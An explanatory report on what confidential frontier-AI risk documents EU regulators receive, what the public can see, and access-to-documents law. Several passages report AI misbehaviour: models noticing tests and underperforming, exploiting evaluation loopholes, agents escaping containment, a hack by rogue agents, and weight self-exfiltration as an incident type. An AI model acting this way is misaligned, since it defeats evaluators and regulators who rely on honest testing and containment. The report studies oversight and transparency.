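# Confidential risk documents on frontier AI: what regulators hold, what the public can check, and alternatives to full publication

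## Who holds risk documents on frontier AI, and who may read them?

Developers of frontier AI write confidential risk documents to tell public authorities how dangerous their most capable models might be, what they have done to contain the danger, and what has gone wrong so far. The developers keep the supporting evidence, and an authority receives only part of the documents and evidence. In the European Union, that authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. In the United States, it may be a state agency or a federal testing body. The public can read even less, usually a summary or a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

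Most of this reporting began voluntarily. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts. By then, a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of this reporting by law.

### Frontier models and models with systemic risk

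A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and producing images. Which models count as frontier changes as more capable ones are released. Laws need a more precise definition, so the EU AI Act uses its own category, the general-purpose model with systemic risk.

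Systemic risk, in the Act, is risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. (Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase more narrowly, for effects such as those on labour markets and human autonomy, and put cyberattacks and loss of control under other headings. In EU law all of these can count.)

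The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law's wording as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter the category. It may have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission may designate it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would pass that threshold in under twelve days.

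The threshold has not changed since the Act was adopted, although the Commission can amend it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that it reflected the technology of 2023 and expected tens of models to cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The legal category now includes models well behind the frontier, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted in it (CSET, 2025). Because the threshold counts only training operations, it can also miss models that developers improve by letting them compute for longer when they answer, a practice that Bengio and colleagues report is increasingly common. The Commission would have to rely on designation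 to cover such models.

### What the documents contain

The Code of Practice contains the fullest public description of these documents. It is a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers may follow to show that they comply with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta said it would not sign.

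That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, centers on two documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. A Safety and Security Model Report applies the Framework to one model and gives the developer's justification for releasing it. The three kinds of content that matter most for secrecy appear in these two documents or in material related to them.

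A risk assessment starts from scenarios of how harm might occur. Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each one, the developer gathers outside information, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the estimate with risk tiers it defined beforehand. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET points out that developers set their own level of acceptable risk. Readers therefore need the threshold and the reasons for it, as well as the test scores, to judge the result.

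A safeguard description covers both safety and security mitigations. Safety mitigations limit what users can get out of the model, by training it to refuse requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and opening access in stages. Security mitigations protect the model itself, above all its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy. Under the Code, the developer must also describe the limitations of its safety mitigations, which is the information that both outside critics and people planning to get around the safeguards would most like to read.

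An incident report deals with harm that has already happened. It mainly describes when the incident began and ended, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, and the model's part in it. The developer also describes its response and recommends what the authority should do. A fuller report adds related patterns, such as near misses, and a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. Developers have already had reason to write such reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has cited the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents as the sort of incident that often crosses borders and is likely to recur.

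### One cyberattack test, from internal file to system card

A single test can illustrate how detail is lost between developer and public. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone break into computer networks. Its engineers build 50 practice networks, each with a weakness that a skilled intruder could find, and let the model attack each one ten times. To measure the most it can do, they switch off its trained refusals and give it good tools, which specialists call elicitation. The model gets into 18 of the 50 networks at least once, and 30 of its 500 attempts succeed.

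The internal file now holds 500 transcripts of the model's actions, the code of the practice networks, the instructions and tools, the scoring rules, and the messages in which staff argued over whether a half-finished break-in should count.

The AI Office can get much of a developer's risk documentation, some of it automatically and some on request. It receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless a national security law requires them. The report should contain an account of the analysis and the developer's case for calling the risk acceptable. The developer keeps a more detailed description of the tests, including strategies and results, which the Code requires it to have ready in case the Office asks. It also keeps most of the transcripts. The Office can therefore recover detail missing from the report, but only if it asks.

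The public can read much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report with a "high-level description" of the results and safeguards. They may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They have to publish the summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and not at all if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment. CSET criticised these conditions for sharply reducing public scrutiny. Developers can choose to disclose more in a system card. In this example, the card might include one line on the cyber test, reporting that the model succeeded in 6% of attempts and remains below the developer's threshold of concern.

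That line would be accurate, and so would one reporting that the model broke into 36% of the networks. An attacker who needs only some computing time to try ten times will care about the second figure. A reader of the system card cannot convert one figure into the other without knowing the scoring rule and the number of attempts. The reader also cannot tell which networks the model broke into, or whether they resembled a small shop's or a power grid's.

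The transcripts can also show signs, which no score conveys, that a model detected a test and underperformed in it. The Code includes this behavior in its definition of deception. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Someone who reads the transcripts might find the model writing that the network looks artificial, or abandoning an attack that was going well. The system card shows both cases only as a low success rate, which readers could mistake for evidence of safety.

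Independent evaluators are sometimes another source of information besides the developer. If they took part in the testing, their available reports go to the AI Office with the Model Report, as far as confidentiality duties allow. The Code also leaves them in control of publishing their own findings, though how much they can publish in practice depends on the contract they signed.

### Three kinds of secrecy

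Complaints about secrecy in this field often conflate three situations: a developer does not give the authority information, an authority holds a document but does not release it, or an authority does not disclose its own rules and actions. One episode from the autumn of 2026 involved all three. After a series of incidents in which AI models escaped the environments meant to confine them, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and practices.

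The demand for "all instances" suggests that the Office did not already have a complete list, which only the companies could have. Apart from concealment, information stays with the developer because the authority has not asked for it, the law does not oblige the developer to volunteer it, or the parties disagree about whether the law applies. For example, the Code requires developers to deliver the Model Report when a model goes on the market, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models a company uses only in-house may still fall under the AI Act. In an open letter to EU leaders, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, write that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Broader publication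 rules would not make public the information that stays with developers, because the authority does not have it.

Once the companies reply, their answers join the Model Reports and incident reports in the Office's files. The Code refers to Article 78 of the AI Act, which covers confidentiality, for how to treat everything that signatories send. The Commission has published the gist of its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but none of the answers. Access requests, summaries, redacted copies and vetted access (permission for approved outsiders to read confidential material under conditions) could make more of this material available.

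A third kind of secrecy covers the authority's own conduct. At the panel's meeting on 23 November, the AI Office briefed the experts on its "first enforcement actions under the AI Act". The Commission mentioned the briefing in its public notice but did not list the actions. An open investigation can be a good reason for silence. Trade secrets are a weaker one, because the number of requests the Office has sent, or the standard by which it judges a Model Report adequate, is information about the Office. Silence on these points also makes the other two kinds of secrecy harder to assess. In the cyberattack example, the quality of the Office's file depends on whether it ever asks for the transcripts. If the Office does not publish how often it uses that power, outsiders cannot tell whether its file is any better than the one the developer chose to send.

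### Timeline

- **10 July 2025.** The Commission published the Code of Practice.
- **2 August 2025.** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply to new models. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.
- **January 2026.** California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect.
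- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began. They include evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
- **August 2026.** The US federal government introduced a voluntary framework for frontier models.
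- **January 2027.** New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect.

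## What do developers give the EU AI Office, and how much of it is published?

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish only one document about each model, a summary of the content used to train it. The rest of the documentation goes to the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model, much of it only on request. The Code of Practice adds more documents and deadlines for sending them, but little that the public can read.

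### The documents

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, though it exempts open-source ones from some requirements. Providers must keep technical documentation, which Annex XI says must cover at least the model's design and training process, the origin of its data, the computing power used, and its known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, it must also cover evaluation methods and results, and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers can record much of this in the Model Documentation Form, a template in the Code's transparency chapter. The form also covers energy use, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so it has not committed to using the form, but it must still keep the documentation.

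Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Of these duties, only incident reporting requires providers to send the Office a document without being asked. The Framework and the Model Report come from the Code rather than the Act. An authority that relied on the Act alone would have to request most of its evidence and know what to request.

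The table lists seven kinds of document. Its details on the Framework, the Model Report, the incident reports and the Measure 10.1 records come from the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Document | Content | Recipient | Timing | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53, Annex XI) | Design, training, data, computing power, energy; for models with systemic risk, also evaluations and adversarial tests | AI Office and national authorities | On request | No duty to publish |
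| Model Documentation Form | Much of the same information in a standard layout | AI Office, national authorities and companies building on the model, each for the items marked for them | On request, for the authorities | No duty to publish |
| Framework | Risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts of when a model will pass the next tier, internal responsibilities | AI Office | Within five business days of internal approval | Summarised version, under conditions |
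| Model Report | One model's risks, test results and safeguards, and the case for releasing it | AI Office | By market release, with a possible delay of 15 business days | Summarised version, under conditions |
| Serious incident reports | Harm, chain of events, the model's part, response, root cause | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days; final report within 60 days of resolution | No duty to publish |
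| Measure 10.1 records | Detailed architecture, evaluations and safeguards; key decisions | AI Office | On request | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Main sources of training data | The public | By market release | Public |

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of storage. It has ten days after learning of its model's part in a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The Code does not provide for publishing any of these reports, even in summary.

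At least once a year, a signatory must check whether it has kept to its own Framework, and record any departures and the reasons for them. Measure 1.4 requires it to send the Office the Framework and any updates, but does not mention this assessment. The Office may therefore have to ask for the record of any departures.

The only document that developers must publish is a summary of the model's training content. Article 53 requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and to follow a template from the AI Office. The template covers the main datasets and the largest web domains from which the developer collected text, but not individual works. The summary is useful to copyright holders, but it contains very little information about whether a model could help to build a weapon.

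### Inside the Model Report

The Model Report is the most complete account of a model's dangers that a developer sends the Office without being asked. It must describe how the developer trained the model, how people use it, and which versions exist. It must also contain the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins) and a specification of how the developer wants the model to behave, including the topics it should refuse.

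The report must also explain in detail why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable, include the safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. It must describe how the developer decided to release the model and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. A critic would most want to read these passages, because developers set their own thresholds for acceptable risk.

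The supporting evidence includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human performance. For the cyberattack test described earlier, the Office should therefore be able to work out how many networks the model broke into, which a reader of the system card could not do.

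The Office automatically receives much less of the raw material. The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the example, the model made 500 attempts and succeeded in 30, so five random transcripts would contain no successful break-in about 73% of the time. The developer must add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, which should include the successes, but it can't add transcripts it has overlooked. If five of the 500 transcripts contained a remark that the network looked artificial, a random sample of five would miss all of them about 95% of the time. The Office would need to read 225 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It has the right to ask for a larger sample, and probably should for a test like this one.

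Other parts of the report would interest competitors more than critics. Signatories describe the techniques and assets they intend to use to develop the model over the next six months. They also report developments that change the general risk landscape, such as new architectures that save computing power or newly discovered scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. Confidentiality is much easier to justify for these passages than for the justification of a release. But the Code does not divide the report into confidential and public parts, so the developer decides what to disclose when it writes the summary.

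A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must send an interim report without delay, justifying the release and describing any changes to the risk landscape. The test results can arrive after the model is on the market. For its most capable models, a signatory updates the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

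### When must a developer publish a summary?

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summarised version only if, and only as far as, this is "necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The Code's glossary does not define "necessary".

A broad reading of when publication is necessary fits the Code's text better than a narrow one. On the narrow reading, publication is almost never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report. But other parts of the same chapter depend on publication. Signatories must gather information from outside their own company, and the Code suggests literature reviews, incident databases and studies of what competing models can do. They may also compare their own model with someone else's using public information. They can do neither well if their competitors publish nothing. The Code also requires readers to interpret every measure in light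 of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A developer that prefers the narrow reading can still adopt it until the Office objects.

The condition probably exists because the Act contains no general duty to publish risk assessments. A code meant to help providers comply with the Act could hardly create one. It could only tie publication to the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The experts who chaired the drafting did not explain this clause when the Code appeared, but they wrote that the chapter had required difficult trade-offs and had faced "challenging legal constraints".

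When a developer removes material to protect its safeguards or commercial information, the Code does not require it to weigh the harm of disclosure against the public's interest in the information, or to mark what it has removed. A summary can therefore leave out a whole test without any sign that the test took place, whereas a black bar in a redacted document would show that something was missing.

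Measure 10.2 specifically requires only high-level descriptions of a model's results and safeguards, not the justification for release, the conditions under which that justification would fail, or the findings of outside evaluators. It sets no minimum content for Frameworks.

How broadly the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models applies depends on the reference model. This may be a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment, or one that was already on the market when the chapter appeared in July 2025 and need not have been through that assessment. A flagship model that is more capable than its predecessors should rarely qualify, but a smaller or cheaper version might. The same classification can release a developer from the six-monthly updates and from the duty to give outside evaluators free access to the model. The public could therefore lose the summary when independent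 researchers also lose a way to check the model.

The developer makes all of these decisions first. The Office can review them because a signatory must justify in the Model Report any claim that its model is similarly safe or safer, and Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions. The developer does not have to explain these decisions to the public, so if no summary appears, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer claimed the exemption, judged publication unnecessary, or broke its commitment.

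This also makes it hard to establish which signatories have complied. Measure 10.2 sets no deadline, requires no particular title and provides for no public register. If a developer has published a document on how it manages risks, or a system card, that does not show that it regards the document as the summarised version that the Code calls for. The AI Office could settle the matter with a list of links, which would not disclose a single trade secret. (Whether the published summaries are informative enough is a separate matter.)

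### Providers outside the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that does not follow an approved code or a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission has suggested that such providers compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It has also warned that they may receive more requests for information, because the Office will know less about them.

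Meta, which refused to sign the Code, must therefore still provide technical documentation on request, publish a summary of training content and, for any model with systemic risk, report incidents. It has not committed to delivering a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The Office can ask for equivalent evidence, and would be wise to do so. Signing affects what the public sees less than the Code's text suggests, because signatories can often argue that their duty to publish a summary of their risk assessment does not apply. Companies outside the Code have no such duty.

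### What Article 78 protects

Articles 53 and 55 both apply the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to information obtained under them, expressly including trade secrets. The Code extends the same treatment to documents that the Act does not mention, such as the Model Report.

The first paragraph of Article 78, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products), notified bodies (which certify them), and anyone else involved in applying the Act. That last group includes outside experts whom the Office hires. The article does not require developers to keep their own documents secret, so Anthropic or Google could publish a complete Model Report without breaching it. Contracts with evaluators or other laws might still restrict parts of the report.

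The same paragraph lists five groups of interests that the recipients must protect:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, in particular inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The list is not exhaustive, because it is introduced by the words "in particular". The duty is to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so other EU legislation can also apply, including the rules on public access to documents. Article 78 therefore does not settle whether the Commission must refuse an access request, though it gives the Commission stronger grounds for refusing one.

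The protection for trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. These include exercising freedom of expression and disclosing misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A whistleblower or journalist might rely on these exceptions, but a researcher who only wants to check a developer's statistics would find that harder.

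Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. Under the Code, by contrast, developers keep their detailed records for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. An authority might delete its copy long before that period ends. If it does, a historian or a court investigating a later disaster would have to depend on the developer's archive.

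The third paragraph of Article 78 requires consultation before certain disclosures, but it is mostly about national authorities and AI used by police, border and asylum services, so it has little bearing on a frontier developer's risk report. The fourth paragraph matters more because it preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, as well as duties to provide information under national criminal law. If an incident report revealed a dangerous flaw in a widely used model, Article 78 would still allow the Commission to warn the public about it without releasing the report.

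The last paragraph lets the Commission and EU governments share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. An American or British regulator could then read a document that is withheld from EU citizens. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected the Office to gain unique information about how companies manage risk, and urged it to work closely with other jurisdictions while respecting trade secrets.

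The official reason for this secrecy is to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities, according to recital 167, which accompanies Article 78 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Neither the recital nor the article mentions public scrutiny.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing. It seems not to have changed the documentation duties for general-purpose models. According to an independent guide titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation made eleven changes and rolled back nothing that was already in force. Articles 53 and 55 had applied to new models for almost a year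 when it took effect.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) affects the Code most directly by removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity across the EU. The lawmakers reasoned that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, meaning that a signatory does not automatically count as complying with the Act. Providers may still rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate. The conditions for publication in Measure 10.2 therefore remain voluntary, and the Commission can no longer make them generally valid by implementing act.

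The Omnibus also allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules on "access to the file" in enforcement proceedings. This right lets a company under investigation see the evidence against it, but does not give the public access. Under a draft from October 2026, even operators of platforms and models would see the file only through outside advisers, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

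The Commission is also sometimes restricted in how it uses information internally. Some AI systems are part of very large online platforms or search engines, which the Digital Services Act regulates. Officials who obtain information under either that law or the AI Act may use it to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so some staff may be unable to use a document the Commission already holds.

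### The dispute over energy figures

Energy reporting is the clearest test so far of what happens when the Code appears to demand less than the Act. Annex XI requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers that do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The Code's Model Documentation Form has a more generous exception. According to the Green Software Foundation, a non-profit, it lets providers claim an exemption if they lack "critical information" from the company that supplied their computing power or hardware.

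Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the AI Act through the legislative process, considered the exemption a violation of the Act and wanted the Commission to fix it when assessing the Code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 29 July 2025 in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*. Three days later, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, found the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In his view, the exemption breaks the binding text of the law and makes the transparency duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure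 application*.

Lagodinsky has the stronger argument, at least for developers that know what kind of chip they used. The exemption has some justification, because a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company may not know how much power they draw, how much electricity goes into cooling, or how often the machines sit idle. But the Act accepts an estimate, and a rough one needs very little information. A provider already has to track its training operations to know whether the Act presumes its model to have systemic risk. In the earlier example, a data centre with 10,000 chips reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations in just under twelve days. If each chip draws between one and two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the training run consumes between 2.8 and 5.6 gigawatt-hours. This estimate is uncertain by a factor of two and leaves out failed runs and experiments, but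 it is far more informative than a blank field.

The figures would not automatically become public, because they belong to the documentation that the Office receives on request. The dispute is about whether the figures will exist for the Office to read. It still matters for secrecy, because no access request, summary or inspection by outsiders can recover a figure that a developer never produced.

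The Commission defended itself by telling Lagodinsky that its role was limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. On that view, the Commission can accept or reject the entire Code but cannot correct a single provision that falls short of the law. The same limit would presumably apply beyond energy, including to Measure 10.2. A critic who thinks that measure's conditions for publication are too weak would have to persuade the Commission that this flaw makes the whole Code inadequate, which would be hard to do over one paragraph.

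The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to address the concerns about energy reporting and explain why it believed it could not assess individual elements of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act, which Lagodinsky had proposed so that the Code would apply uniformly across the EU. That last question became moot in July, when the Digital Omnibus abolished the Commission's power to approve the Code this way.

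Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy consumption data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act or rewrite the Code herself. The Commission has ordered a study on how to measure AI's energy use, from development and training to everyday operation. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the study could lead to a public label for energy and emissions. A standard way to measure energy use would make missing figures harder to excuse, and a label would give the public information it currently has no right to see under Annex XI.

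## Can the public obtain these documents by requesting them from the Commission?

Anyone who lives in the EU may ask the Commission for a Model Report, but the Commission would probably refuse. No such request appears to be on the public record as of early December 2026. The closest precedent is a journalist's request for a report in which the social media platform X assessed its own risks. That case lasted more than two and a half years, and the Commission never released any of the report.

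### The right of access

*Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) gives the right to request documents to EU citizens, wherever they live, and to people and organisations based in an EU country. They don't have to give a reason. The right covers documents the Commission received from others as well as those it wrote. A French citizen in Boston, but not an American there, can therefore ask for a Model Report.

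Under detailed rules the European Commission adopted in December 2024, officials search only documents the Commission holds and refuse any application that would require them to create a new one. The search would cover a Model Report that a developer has delivered to the AI Office, but not most of the 500 transcripts in the earlier cyberattack example, because those never left the developer. An applicant also cannot use the Regulation to find out how many Model Reports the Office has received, unless an existing document contains the figure.

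The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 if the application is complex. After a refusal, the applicant has 15 working days to request a review by filing a confirmatory application. The Commission's Secretariat-General handles the review under the same time limits, so the two stages should take the Commission at most 60 working days, or about twelve weeks. If it misses the final deadline, its silence counts as a refusal. The applicant can then ask the General Court to annul the decision, or complain to the European Ombudsman.

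The European Commission received 6,434 initial applications for documents in 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026). About 360 went to DG Connect, the department that includes the AI Office. The Commission granted partial access to almost half of the documents requested, but most applications are for less sensitive material than a frontier developer's risk report. Personal data accounted for 55% of the exceptions applied at the initial stage, commercial interests for 14%, and the protection of inspections, investigations and audits for 8%. That last share was 22% at the review stage.

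### When the Commission may refuse

Article 4 of the Regulation lists the grounds for refusal. Some are absolute, including public security, defence, international relations and privacy. If disclosure would harm one of these interests, the Commission must refuse, however useful the document would be to the public. The courts rarely question an institution's view of public security. In a judgment reproduced by Statewatch, a civil liberties group, the Court of Justice accepted that the Council has "a wide discretion" in judging such harm.

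Other grounds for refusal include protecting commercial interests, including intellectual property, and protecting the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. Where these grounds apply, the Commission must still release a document, despite the harm, if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The applicant has to identify that interest and show how releasing this particular document would serve it.

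The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request*. The Commission cannot withhold a document merely because it concerns a company. If only some passages are sensitive, it must remove them and release the rest.

When someone outside the Commission wrote the document, the Commission normally consults the author, who gets at least five working days to reply. The Commission then makes its own decision. If it decides to release the document over the author's objection, it must wait ten working days so the author can ask the General Court to block the release. A developer could therefore delay or prevent the release of its Model Report by going to court, even if the Commission rejected its objection.

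A document released under the Regulation becomes available to everyone. The Commission cannot use this procedure to give a Model Report to a university laboratory and withhold it from the developer's competitors, or from someone who wants to bypass the model's safeguards. It therefore has to judge the harm of releasing the report to all of them.

### The general presumption of non-disclosure

The Commission normally has to read the requested document and explain how releasing each withheld part would cause harm. Under a general presumption of non-disclosure, it can refuse the whole document without doing either. According to a Commission letter published by the European Ombudsman, the Court of Justice has allowed this for categories of documents to which, in its words, "considerations of a generally similar kind are likely to apply".

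The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* lists the leading cases in which the courts have accepted a presumption against disclosure. They cover files on State aid (*Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau*, 2010), mergers (*Agrofert*, 2012), the stage before the Commission takes a member state to court (*LPN*, 2013), and investigations by the EU's anti-fraud office (*Homoki*, 2021). In each of these fields, the rules give outsiders no right to see the Commission's file and require the Commission to keep it confidential. The courts reasoned that access requests would let the public get around those rules and could undermine the investigations.

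An applicant can still try to show that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The official keywords of the General Court's *Huhtamaki Holding Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), a State aid case, describe the presumption against disclosure as "not irrebuttable", but the company lost. Applicants also have to argue for a document's importance without having read it.

The Commission's 2024 rules list the documents to which it applies a presumption. These include files from procedures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and from "comparable administrative procedures". The list does not name the AI Act, but the Commission could argue that supervision of AI models is comparable.

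Putting a document on such a list does not by itself make it secret. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* points out that no court had recognised a presumption for DSA files when the Commission adopted the rules, although an internal briefing described the list as codifying existing case law. The General Court has also held that an institution's own rules must comply with the Regulation.

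De Capitani and others have challenged the 2024 rules in court. The environmental law organisation ClientEarth filed a separate challenge on 22 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *NGO ClientEarth taking European Commission to EU Court of Justice* (2025). Both cases were pending in November 2025, and no judgment appears to have followed. A ruling on the DSA entry would largely determine whether the Commission can extend the same treatment to AI.

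### The request for X's risk assessment

The DSA requires very large online platforms to assess each year how their services might contribute to problems such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They send a report on the assessment to the Commission and must publish it within three months of receiving an independent audit. They may first remove confidential information and passages that could endanger security or users.

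X delivered its first report on 14 September 2023. Twelve days later, Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative news outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for a copy (Fanta, 2023, *X's DSA risk assessment*). The Commission's DG Connect refused on 8 November, citing X's commercial interests.

Fanta asked for a review the next day. He argued that X had already published a lot about the same subjects, and that information a company gives a supervisor about its public obligations should not count as a business secret. He compared the report to a health inspection of a restaurant, which customers need to judge whether it is safe to eat there.

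The Commission should have answered by 30 November, unless it extended the deadline. On 18 December, it announced that it had opened a formal investigation into X, partly on the basis of the report. It refused Fanta's application again on 20 June 2024, this time relying on a general presumption that disclosure would harm the investigation and X's commercial interests. Because the Commission assesses a request on the facts at the time of its decision, by delaying it gained a ground for refusal that did not exist when the first deadline passed.

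The Commission's main argument was that DSA investigations resemble competition cases in that only the parties concerned may see the file and the Commission must keep what it learns confidential. It also feared that outsiders would interfere with the investigation and that companies would cooperate less if they expected their documents to become public.

Fanta complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the report, and on 15 November she told the Commission that a general presumption was unreasonable. X published a redacted version on 27 November, the last day allowed under the DSA. Fanta objected that key parts were missing, so the inquiry continued.

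On 3 November 2025, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found that the Commission's use of the presumption was maladministration, mainly because the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports whether or not an investigation is under way, so the reports could not be entirely confidential. She also warned that the presumption could keep reports from being individually reviewed for years, since platforms write similar ones every year and investigations are long. She recommended that the Commission examine the report itself, including the passages X had redacted, and give specific reasons for anything it still withheld.

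The European Commission rejected the recommendation. Its best argument was that the DSA lets the platform decide first what to redact, and that releasing a report early would take away that opportunity and make the later duty to publish pointless. This is a reasonable argument for waiting until 27 November 2024, but it does not explain why the Commission would not examine the redactions after X had published its version. The Commission said only that it had not contested them.

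It also argued that officials would have to judge highly sensitive information themselves if a company did not respond to a consultation. It said that an interest in checking a platform's compliance, or in understanding the risks of using the platform, was private, and that many private interests did not add up to a public one.

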